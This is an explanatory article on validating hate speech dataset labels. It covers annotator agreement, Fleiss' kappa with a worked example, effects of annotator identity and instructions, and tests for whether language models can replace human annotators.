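# Annotator agreement and label validation in hate speech datasets: Fleiss' kappa, excluded items and coverage

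## What it means to validate a label

A hate speech dataset is a collection of short texts, mostly social media posts, each with a label such as "hateful" or "non-hateful". Developers use these datasets to build detection models, which are programs that predict a text's label. Platforms use the models to find posts that may break their rules, and researchers use them to study online hate on a scale that no team of readers could manage. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. Seventy of the datasets drew on Twitter, now X.

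During training, a program adjusts a model's parameters until the model's predictions come close to the labels in the dataset. Developers then test the model on texts it wasn't trained on and count how often its predictions match the labels. The model learns mistakes in the training labels, and if the test labels contain the same mistakes, repeating them raises its score. The score doesn't reveal these mistakes, so someone has to check the labels by other means.

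No instrument measures hatefulness, so the only evidence on whether a sentence is hateful is how people read it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) argue in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the line between hateful and merely offensive posts depends on the reader, the reader's community and the reader's threshold for harm, and is not an objective fact. A clear definition narrows the question a good deal, so one need not accept this view entirely. But checking a label still means asking several people about the same text and comparing their answers. Each text is an item, and whoever labels it is an annotator, usually a person and sometimes a model in a person's place.

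### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech, as *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it and as the term is used here, is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. Protected groups are defined by age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or sexual orientation. The list broadly follows anti-discrimination law in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

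Some items are easy to label under this definition, such as "I hate immigrants" (hateful) and "I love immigrants" (non-hateful). "Artists are parasites to our society" is harder. It abuses a group, but Röttger and colleagues label it non-hateful because a profession is not a protected characteristic. An annotator who goes by tone and forgets the definition may well call it hateful.

Other items stay difficult even for an annotator with the definition at hand. One reader takes "This country has taken in enough [IDENTITY]" (the placeholder stands for a group's name) as an opinion about migration numbers, and another takes it as hostility to the people themselves. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports that annotation gets harder wherever annotators must tell hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. Reclaimed slurs, which members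 of a group use among themselves without contempt, are harder still, because the text alone often does not reveal who is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators answered several questions about posts containing such words, and their agreement score did not exceed 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 0.80 counts as high.

Definitions differ between projects too. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025) point out in *DEFVERIFY* that a model built around Belgian law might treat language as a protected characteristic while a model for another country would not, and that projects disagree on whether a historically dominant group, such as men, can be a target at all. Two datasets can therefore give the same sentence opposite labels without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets (17%) reported no definition, which makes it hard to say what a correct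 label would be in those datasets.

### Collected datasets and test suites

To build a collected dataset, researchers gather real posts, have several people judge each one, and use their votes to choose a gold label, which is treated as correct when models are trained or tested on the data. HateXplain, the collection that Muhumuza and colleagues reanalysed, has 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers judged each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and in the usual practice the majority decides the label. If two choose hate speech and one chooses offensive, the post enters training as hate speech and the third answer is discarded. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

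In a test suite, by contrast, the writers create each item to test a particular ability of a model, and they fix its gold label before any annotator sees the text. Most items in HateCheck, the test suite that Röttger and colleagues built, come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", in which they filled the slot with each of seven target groups. Annotators then judged the finished items, and Röttger and colleagues used their votes to check whether the text expressed what they had intended.

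The same votes can thus mean different things. Suppose an item in a test suite has the label "hateful", but all five annotators who read it answer "non-hateful". Despite their complete agreement, the item has failed, because its text does not convey what it was written to convey. In a collected dataset, the same five votes would have produced the label "non-hateful", and nobody would have seen a problem. Validating a test suite's labels therefore requires comparing the votes with those labels, as well as measuring agreement among annotators.

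Researchers who write a test suite can also leave out hard material. Röttger and colleagues wrote no tests for humour, because neither the research literature nor their interviews with staff of anti-hate organisations showed broad consensus on when a joke is hateful. "It's a value judgment thing", one interviewee told them. This was a sensible choice for a suite that needs clear labels, but it also means that high agreement on the remaining items is partly due to the selection. Researchers who collect real posts have to deal with whatever jokes those posts contain.

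### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if other annotators following the same instructions would give the same ones, and valid if they capture what the dataset's makers meant to capture. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings stay within 0.1°C on a mercury thermometer but vary by up to 0.4°C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If the factory had printed its scale two degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent, but they would all be wrong.

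Researchers can measure reliability by comparing annotators with one another, usually with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa divides the agreement annotators reached beyond chance by the maximum they could have reached beyond chance. Validity has no comparable measure because there is no correct scale to check the labels against.

Reliability is a precondition of validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Artstein and Poesio give this standard argument in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They also stress that reliability does not guarantee validity, because two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and make the same mistake.

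A label can be reliable but wrong. For example, five annotators who don't know African American English might read a tweet in which one friend greets another in that dialect, and all label it offensive. They agree perfectly, and five more annotators from the same pool would probably choose the same label, so it is reliable. But anyone who speaks the dialect would recognise a friendly greeting.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that something like this happens in real datasets. In two widely used Twitter datasets, tweets with the vocabulary of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers also ran an experiment in which crowdworkers said whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when the workers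 saw only the text. A separate set of workers, who saw the same text along with the tweet's likely dialect, answered "yes" 33.1% of the time.

The right figure is not necessarily 33.1%. As Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have softened their answers so as not to seem prejudiced. Any two workers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, so the five annotators who all misread a greeting are an extreme case of a milder tendency. The experiment does show that the labels depended on something the annotators did not know, and that recruiting more annotators with the same gap in their knowledge would not have exposed it. Models trained on such labels learn the same errors. Of the tweets not labelled offensive, a classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on one of the two datasets wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned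 English.

Annotators' beliefs can have the same effect as ignorance of a dialect. Later work by Sap and others, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that the more racist annotators' beliefs were, the less often they judged anti-Black posts toxic and the more often they judged posts in African American English toxic. A pool of annotators with similar beliefs could agree very well on such labels. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, add that the group a text attacks may make up only a small share of the annotators, so the majority can outvote the people best placed to judge the harm.

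### Disputed items and ambiguous items

An agreement rule is the condition that an item must meet to stay in the dataset. HateCheck's rule, for example, was that at least four of five annotators had to choose the gold label. An item that fails the rule for any reason is a disputed item. An ambiguous item is a disputed item on which careful annotators who understand the instructions still differ. Two careless votes against the gold label can therefore make an item disputed under HateCheck's rule without making it ambiguous.

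A three-to-two split can come from fatigue or from a real disagreement over what the text means. Researchers cannot tell which from the votes alone, so they have had to go back to the texts or the annotators.

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness. A linguist assigned each tweet a likely reason for the disagreement. For 1,699 tweets, about two thirds, the main reason was subjectivity, as with "U r going to jail", which some people read as a threat and others don't. Carelessness was the reason for 12. These figures probably understate carelessness in general, because the dataset's makers had already screened out poor crowdworkers, and a linguist reading a borderline tweet afterwards cannot know whether one of the five pressed the wrong button.

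Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, got a different result by having the annotators revisit their own answers. The task was more complex: annotators had to say what a Reddit comment implied, about whom, and in what light. On 47 English comments, all three annotators had given identical answers in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. Once they had corrected their mistakes, and answers they accepted as equally correct were counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. The sample is small and includes only comments on which the annotators already agreed about the preliminary questions, such as whether the comment was toxic. Still, much of the apparent disagreement disappeared on review, which is a good reason not to treat every split vote as a sign of ambiguity.

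HateXplain offers evidence of real disagreement, because its annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where annotators were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. People who misread a post would be unlikely to do that. They probably saw the same thing and drew the line between the two labels in different places, though with three annotators per post, a mistake can't be ruled out in any given case.

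Excluding disputed items makes a dataset's labels cleaner, and nine of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues were built this way. It can also reduce coverage, which is how fully a dataset represents the target groups and the kinds of hateful and non-hateful speech it is meant to cover. If the disputed items are mostly about one group, or mostly reclaimed slurs, removing them takes that group or kind of speech out of the data, and a model's score will no longer reflect how it handles them. HateCheck's makers removed 173 items, although only 22 had failed the agreement rule, to keep every target group equally represented.

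### The steps in order

1. The makers of a dataset write the instructions and choose the annotators, which largely settles what agreement will mean.
2. Several annotators label each item independently, and the makers calculate Fleiss' kappa from the votes.
3. They interpret the value, which depends on how common each label is as well as on how well the annotators agree.
4. They turn the votes into gold labels, or in a test suite compare the votes with the labels already fixed, and decide what happens to disputed items.
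5. They count what any exclusions have removed, group by group and by kind of speech.
6. They examine how far the disputed items change the scores of models, and whether to keep those items with the full spread of votes in place of a single label.
7. They publish the votes, the rule and the exclusions in enough detail for someone else to repeat the check.

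## Choosing the instructions and the annotators

Before annotation begins, the makers of a dataset have to decide whether annotators will apply a written rule for hate speech, even if they disagree with it, or give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

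### A fixed rule or personal judgement

A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, since a model trained on annotators' private opinions would enforce those opinions. A researcher who studies how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, which record those opinions. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels then mix a half-applied definition with personal opinion and serve neither purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives an example of instructions that don't fit the purpose. Annotators who follow loose instructions will label some implicit hate as hateful, so their labels are unsuitable for training a model that should flag only explicit attacks on sexual minorities.

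The choice between prescriptive and descriptive instructions also determines what a split vote means. Under a prescriptive rule, a split means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the dataset's makers can correct the vote or rewrite the rule. In a descriptive project, the split may be the disagreement they want to record. Kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is, and a low value isn't evidence of poor annotators or a poor dataset. The makers still have to catch mistakes, but they have no rule to check the votes against.

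Most hate speech datasets exist to train programs that give each post one label. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) therefore recommends the prescriptive approach for most of them, though it notes that experts disagree even about criminal law, the strictest rule available. Another advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can read it and object to it. But if the people targeted by hate speech have no part in choosing the belief it expresses, the rule may leave out what they know.

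Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful.

| Group | What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | The question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
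| Control | The prescriptive question and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a very large difference to annotator agreement, but a short definition made none. The control group and the descriptive group also did not differ systematically in which posts their annotators disagreed on, so people given only a short definition probably relied on their own opinions.

The size of the gain may be partly due to the posts used. They came from a corpus in which 77.4% of the items are labelled "offensive" and only 5.8% "hate speech", according to Khurana and colleagues. If the 200 posts were similar, a guideline that distinguishes merely offensive posts from hate speech would have settled the label for many of them. Guidelines might help less with posts that are hard to label for other reasons, such as irony.

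Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had already found that a short definition does little to improve agreement. They showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the people who had read the definition did not consistently agree more than the others.

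The definition did change their answers. Those who read it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, against 17.6% in the other group, and their answers to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned differed in only 18 of 500 pairs. They seem to have accepted Twitter's view that hate speech should be banned, but still disagreed about which tweets were hate speech. The study used only 20 tweets, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in agreement. But expertise didn't lead to high agreement either. When the researchers labelled 541 tweets in pairs, their alpha was 0.38.

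Short definitions probably fail because they leave so much for annotators to decide. Khurana and colleagues broke the definitions behind six widely used datasets into nine aspects, such as whether a stereotype is enough and whether incitement to discrimination counts. Every definition omitted at least one aspect. HateXplain's definition covers which groups can be targets but doesn't mention slurs, stereotypes or incitement, so each annotator had to decide alone how to treat them.

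### The labels on offer

Wang and colleagues found 34 datasets with a plain yes-or-no label and 24 that make annotators choose one of several exclusive labels. Another 54 arrange the labels in a hierarchy, and in 43 of these the annotator first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the post is abusive, before choosing more specific labels.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that a yes-or-no label is quick to explain and that annotators usually agree on it more than on a complex scheme. Some of that agreement comes from having fewer labels to choose from. If one annotator thinks a post is offensive and another thinks it is harmless, they disagree in a dataset with three labels but agree on "non-hateful" in a dataset with two. A finer set of labels records this difference of opinion but leads to more disputed items.

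Dataset makers can also test several labeling schemes before choosing one. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, did this for language hostile to autistic people. Her annotators scored sentences on a scale, answered a series of questions that an algorithm turned into a score, and ranked sentences. Afterwards, the annotators simplified the labels in a joint session. The resulting dataset includes the sentences around each sentence, because some remarks look harmless until the context shows that they refer to the debunked link between vaccines and autism.

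An "unsure" option lets annotators avoid guessing, but it complicates combining their votes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) used a scale on which "very toxic" was −2, "toxic" −1, "unsure" 0 and "not toxic" 1. If five annotators are all unsure about a comment, its average is 0. If two call it toxic, two call it not toxic and one is unsure, its average is also 0, although four people had a definite opinion. Kappa has a related problem, since it counts two "unsure" votes as agreement even though neither annotator has judged the text.

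The items in a test suite are invented, and some may be sentences that nobody would write, so it helps to let annotators flag an item as unrealistic as well as label it, as HateCheck did. Without that option, an annotator who finds a sentence absurd can only express this through the label, and the vote then looks like a judgement about hate.

### Training and test items

Training can raise agreement a great deal. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics but had no particular expertise in hate speech. One remote training session seemed unlikely to be enough, so annotators worked in pairs on the same posts over several rounds. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. However, these are raw percentages, and hateful posts were rare, with 225 in the final dataset. Two annotators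 will also agree more often if both become more hesitant to call a post hateful, so the rise may overstate how much better they recognised hate speech.

In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), one of the three annotators who had helped develop the labelling scheme left about halfway through the work. The replacement practised on tweets that the others had already labelled, discussed the disagreements with a researcher, and began regular work after reaching the same reliability as the others. This is good practice for a prescriptive dataset because it shows that the original annotators can teach the rule to someone else, though not that the rule is sound. In a descriptive project it would do harm, because the replacement would learn to give other people's opinions.

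Test items raise the same difficulty. Dataset makers use these items, which have a known answer, to screen annotators beforehand or to catch careless ones during the work. If the known answer is a matter of opinion, they remove people for disagreeing. Goyal and colleagues required candidates to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, but sensibly left out ambiguous examples about the groups they planned to study. Wang and colleagues found annotator tests in 12 of their 135 datasets and introductory training in 13. For 69 datasets, the makers reported no quality checks or described them unclearly.

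### Votes per item

Among the datasets that assign each item to only some of the annotators, Wang and colleagues found that most use two annotators per item, and that in 13 datasets a single annotator handled each item at some stage. The number of votes per item affects which items an agreement rule keeps and limits what the makers can claim about opinion beyond their own annotators.

Suppose 40% of a population would call a post hateful. If five people drawn at random vote on it, there is a 32% chance that most of them will call it hateful, the opposite of the population's majority view. That chance is still 15% with 25 voters and falls to about 1% with 123, the number of annotations on every comment in DICES-990, one of the datasets that *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) covers.

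Röttger and colleagues therefore estimate that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Few budgets allow this. In one study discussed below, 641 people rated 15 posts, and the same number of ratings would have given five votes each to more than 1,900 posts. A prescriptive project can manage with few votes per item, since the votes only need to catch errors in applying a rule. A descriptive project uses the votes to survey opinion, and three per item are too few to represent its spread.

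### Who the annotators are

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of people in the United States to measure how strongly annotators' racist beliefs are associated with low ratings of anti-Black posts. In one, 641 participants rated 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, for offensiveness and racism. They also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including beliefs that deny racial inequality or express resentment towards racial minorities.

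Participants who scored higher on the racist beliefs questionnaire tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). The squared correlations imply that these beliefs account for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in participants' average ratings. The correlations with political conservatism were weaker, at −0.37 for offensiveness and −0.44 for racism. The difference by race was smaller. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

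The other study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 people, 571 posts and six annotators per post. Stronger racist beliefs again went with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the coefficients were modest, at −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. The two studies used different statistics, so their figures can't be compared directly. However, the first study used fifteen posts picked as clear examples of their type, which is a good way to bring out an effect, so the makers of a typical dataset should probably expect something nearer to the second study's weaker result.

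Goyal and colleagues had more data and found small average differences. They recruited a pool of African American annotators, a pool of LGBTQ annotators, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments, with five ratings per comment. The control pool's odds of rating a comment more toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The differences were largest for threats, with odds ratios of 0.82 and 0.71.

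On about 12% of the comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or the LGBTQ pool differed from that of the control pool by at least one point on the four-point scale. The specialised pool sometimes saw more toxicity and sometimes less, so the differences largely cancelled out in the overall averages. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two groups of five from the same population would also differ this much now and then. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no difference. Annotators' identity seems to matter much more for particular comments than for the overall rate of toxic labels.

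Newer work also finds small effects, and their direction depends on the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, hate speech labels were weakly associated with annotators' ideology (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label posts as hate speech. In the studies by Sap and colleagues, conservatives had been less likely to object, but those posts were anti-Black, whereas election posts attack many kinds of people. There is no general conservative or liberal threshold for hate speech that a dataset's makers could correct for. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyzes 44,813 hate speech ratings by annotators' race. Its results likewise show which features of a text go with higher ratings among white and non-white annotators, but don't describe fixed traits of either group.

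Recruiting by race or gender alone will not balance a pool of annotators, since beliefs had a larger effect than either in studies that measured both. Reporting who the annotators were at least lets others look for a skew, but this information is missing for 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey.

### Whether targeted groups should label posts about themselves

Goyal and colleagues go further and argue that the people a post targets should label it, because they know the dialect, the reclaimed words and the coded insults, and they bear the harm when a model gets these wrong. The paper cites earlier work in which amateur annotators were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel posts as racist or sexist.

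This arrangement also means that people who already receive the abuse read it for a living. To protect their annotators, Goyal and colleagues estimated each comment's toxicity in advance with Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, and limited comments above a threshold to 30% of the sample. Annotators could discuss the task in a chatroom and knew they had been selected for their identity. The recruiting company kept their personal details from the researchers. These protections are real, but the cap leaves fewer of the items that the group was recruited to judge, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the detector used to enforce it makes mistakes.

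Recruitment also limits which groups a dataset can cover. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset meant to represent community voices, kept eight of the 13 vulnerable groups in the collection it started from. It chose groups that were likely to face abuse online in North America and were well represented on the platform used to hire annotators. Small groups are the hardest to recruit from, and each of their members would have the most to read.

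A reasonable compromise is to send members of a group the posts where their knowledge is likely to change the label, such as those with dialect or possible reclaimed slurs, and to give open threats to the general pool. This reduces the burden on group members but doesn't remove it. The project also needs a way to stop the general pool from outvoting them. Annotators' well-being gets little attention in research, and Wang and colleagues found only nine papers in their survey that discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers.

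### The same annotator on another day

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and had them label the same texts again two to eight weeks later, with half of the texts in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished both rounds, and the results cover the 22 who passed every attention check.

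These annotators repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language did not reduce their consistency. Individual rates ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, so an annotator who reversed four in five yes-or-no answers more likely mixed up the options than changed their mind that often.

On average, different annotators agree with each other at most as often as they agree with themselves on a second reading. Suppose that annotator *a* calls a given item hateful with probability *p*ₐ on any one reading. Two independent readings by this annotator match with probability *p*ₐ² + (1 − *p*ₐ)². Independent readings by two annotators, *a* and *b*, match with probability *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + (1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *p*ᵦ). Averaged over a large pool, the first probability exceeds the second by twice the variance of *p* among the annotators, which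 cannot be negative.

In this experiment, pairs of annotators agreed on 64.2% of labels (kappa 0.28) and disagreed on 35.8%, while individual annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.5% of the time. By the reasoning above, about seven tenths of the disagreement came from annotators changing their own answers and three tenths from lasting differences between them. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and fairly uniform, and because people who remember an earlier answer are likely to repeat it. But it suggests why the effects of identity on labels tend to be small, since identity can explain only the lasting differences.

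The instructions were descriptive, with a brief definition and two examples. Detailed rules would probably raise the ceiling on agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts working under closer supervision relabeled abusive language and matched their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.89.

Asking annotators to label a few items twice takes little extra work and checks whether they are consistent. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends this especially for subjective tasks, because it needs no correct answer and someone who disagrees with everyone else can still be consistent. Repeated items can also help explain disagreement. If annotators disagree with each other but each repeats their own label, the item divides opinion. If they also change their own labels, the text is probably unclear or difficult.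 Rizvi's annotators had low self-agreement on anti-autistic language, which she takes as a sign that the task is difficult.

### Language models as annotators

Dataset makers can give a language model the annotation guidelines as a prompt and use its answer in place of an annotator's vote. The model can label thousands of posts without fatigue in the time a person needs for a few dozen.

A prompt can change a model's labels in unintended ways. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reviews earlier studies in which cues about a party changed models' labels for political text, while cues about place, assigned personas and suggested answers changed their hate speech labels. People's labels also vary with their backgrounds, but dataset makers can survey annotators about those. With a model, they have to vary the prompt and compare the labels.

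How well a model reproduces disagreement among people is harder to establish. One approach is to ask the same model many times and treat the spread of its answers as a spread of opinion, but the question has to suit that purpose. One of the hate speech prompts in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) asks for the label that most human annotators would choose. If a model predicted with certainty that three in five people would call a post hateful, it should answer "hateful" every time, and its answers would not show that two in five disagreed. The spread of answers to this question measures the model's uncertainty about the majority label. Estimating the size of the minority requires asking for a percentage or having the model answer as particular kinds of people, and the second option brings back the problem of personas.

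Any comparison also needs a measure of how well people do. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tested 17 models, had 55 people from varied cultural backgrounds label 100 hate speech samples to estimate the best agreement one could hope for. This is sounder than expecting a model to match a gold label every time, since the people who produced that label would not.

### The alternative annotator test

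No particular kappa between a model and the human majority separates models that are good enough to use from those that aren't. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a narrower test of whether the model matches the rest of a group of human annotators at least about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

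1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each item, work out the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and the items on which Ana's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives the two "advantage probabilities".
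3. Choose an allowance, written ε, for the money and effort that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether Ana's advantage probability exceeds the model's by less than ε. If the result is significant, the model wins against Ana.
5. Repeat this with every other annotator left out in turn, and apply a correction for running several related tests.
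6. Work out the share of annotators against whom the model wins. If it is at least half, the model passes.

Suppose crowdworkers annotate 100 items. The model is closer to the other annotators than Ana is on 18 items, Ana is closer on 12, and they tie on 70. The model's advantage probability is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.82. With the allowance ε at 0.1, the t-statistic is −2.9 and the p-value is about 0.002, so the model wins. With ε at 0, the p-value is about 0.14 and the model doesn't win on the same votes. The result thus depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05.

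Rare labels are a serious problem for hate speech. Suppose all three annotators agree that five of 100 posts are hateful and 95 are not, and a model answers "non-hateful" every time. The model ties with each annotator on 95 posts and loses on five, so the advantage probabilities are 0.95 for the model and 1.00 for the annotator. The gap of 0.05 is smaller than the allowance of 0.1, and the p-value is about 0.01 for each annotator, so the model passes against all three without finding any hateful posts. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness and propose weighting each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The five hateful posts then count for as much as the other 95 together, the gap grows to 0.5, and the model fails.

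None of their ten datasets concerns hate speech. On nine of them, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. In the dataset closest to hate speech, experts judged the emotional support that chatbots and people gave to queer teenagers. Two of the models won against three of the four experts, but every model failed on four of the ten questions that the experts answered. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the pass rates are out of date, but the procedure is still usable. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), published in November, models still passed in only about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

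The newer test, *AltRA-Test*, is also better suited to crowdsourced votes, which usually come from many workers who each label a handful of items. The original version works best when the same few people label all the test items. *AltRA-Test* repeatedly draws a random sample of items and several human votes on each, and replaces one of those votes with the model's. The test supports using the model if agreement in the mixed panel is at most a set margin lower than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough.

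Passing either test does not show that a model can reproduce disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the score is plain agreement, the ideal model for their test always gives the majority label, so it never sides with a minority. They point out that in hate speech the dissenter is often one sensitive annotator from an underrepresented group who has noticed what the others missed. For such tasks they suggest giving more weight to items that a single annotator flagged, to the votes of annotators from minority groups, or to particular hate speech labels. Each of these requires the makers to decide in advance whose judgement should count for more.

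## Calculating Fleiss' kappa

Annotators who label at random still agree on some items. Two annotators who each toss a coin to choose between "hateful" and "non-hateful" agree on about half the items, and two who pick at random among three labels agree on about a third. The raw percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance, which Fleiss' kappa corrects for. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) introduced the measure for items that each receive the same number of votes, though not necessarily from the same people.

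### The formula

Let *n* be the number of items, *r* the number of votes on each item and *q* the number of possible labels. For item *i* and label *k*, *r*ᵢₖ is the number of annotators who gave the item that label. The symbol Σₖ means a sum over all labels, and Σᵢ means a sum over all items.

1. Agreement on one item is the share of pairs of annotators who gave it the same label: *P*ᵢ = Σₖ *r*ᵢₖ(*r*ᵢₖ − 1) / [*r*(*r* − 1)].
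2. Observed agreement is the average over all items: *P*ₒ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *P*ᵢ.
3. Each label's share of all the votes is *p*ₖ = (1/*nr*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ, and expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares: *P*ₑ = Σₖ *p*ₖ².
4. Kappa is κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Expected agreement, *P*ₑ, is the probability that two votes drawn at random with replacement from the whole dataset carry the same label. The denominator, 1 − *P*ₑ, is the most by which observed agreement could exceed *P*ₑ, and kappa is negative if observed agreement is lower than *P*ₑ. If every vote in the dataset carries the same label, *P*ₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

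### Ten posts by hand

Five annotators label ten posts as hateful or non-hateful. The numbers of "hateful" votes are 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A post's agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave it the same label. Five annotators form ten pairs, and a four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement, so the post's agreement is 0.6.

| "Hateful" votes | "Non-hateful" votes | Posts | Agreeing pairs out of 10 | Agreement on each post |
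|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |

The agreement scores for the ten posts add up to 8.2, so observed agreement is 0.82. Of the 50 votes, 27 are "hateful" (0.54) and 23 "non-hateful" (0.46), so expected agreement is 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.2916 + 0.2116 = 0.5032. Kappa is (0.8200 − 0.5032) / (1 − 0.5032) = 0.3168 / 0.4968 = 0.64.

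The annotators' agreement was thus 64% of the way from chance to perfect. This does not mean that 64% of the labels are right or that 64% of the posts were easy. Only five of the 50 votes went against the majority on their post, but that was enough to lower kappa from 1 to 0.64.

### Why agreement comes before exclusion

If the makers keep only posts on which at least four annotators agree, they drop the post with a three-to-two split. For the nine remaining posts, observed agreement is 7.8 / 9 = 0.867, and 24 of 45 votes are "hateful", so expected agreement is 0.502. Kappa rises to 0.73, although no annotator has changed a vote. If the makers keep only unanimous posts, six remain and kappa is exactly 1.

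Keeping only the items on which at least four of five annotators agree raises kappa even when the labels are random. If five people label a large dataset by tossing coins, their kappa is about 0. At least four of the five coins match in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, two of them unanimous and ten split four to one. The observed agreement on the items kept is therefore (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.67. Expected agreement is still 0.5, so kappa rises to 0.33, which looks like modest agreement.

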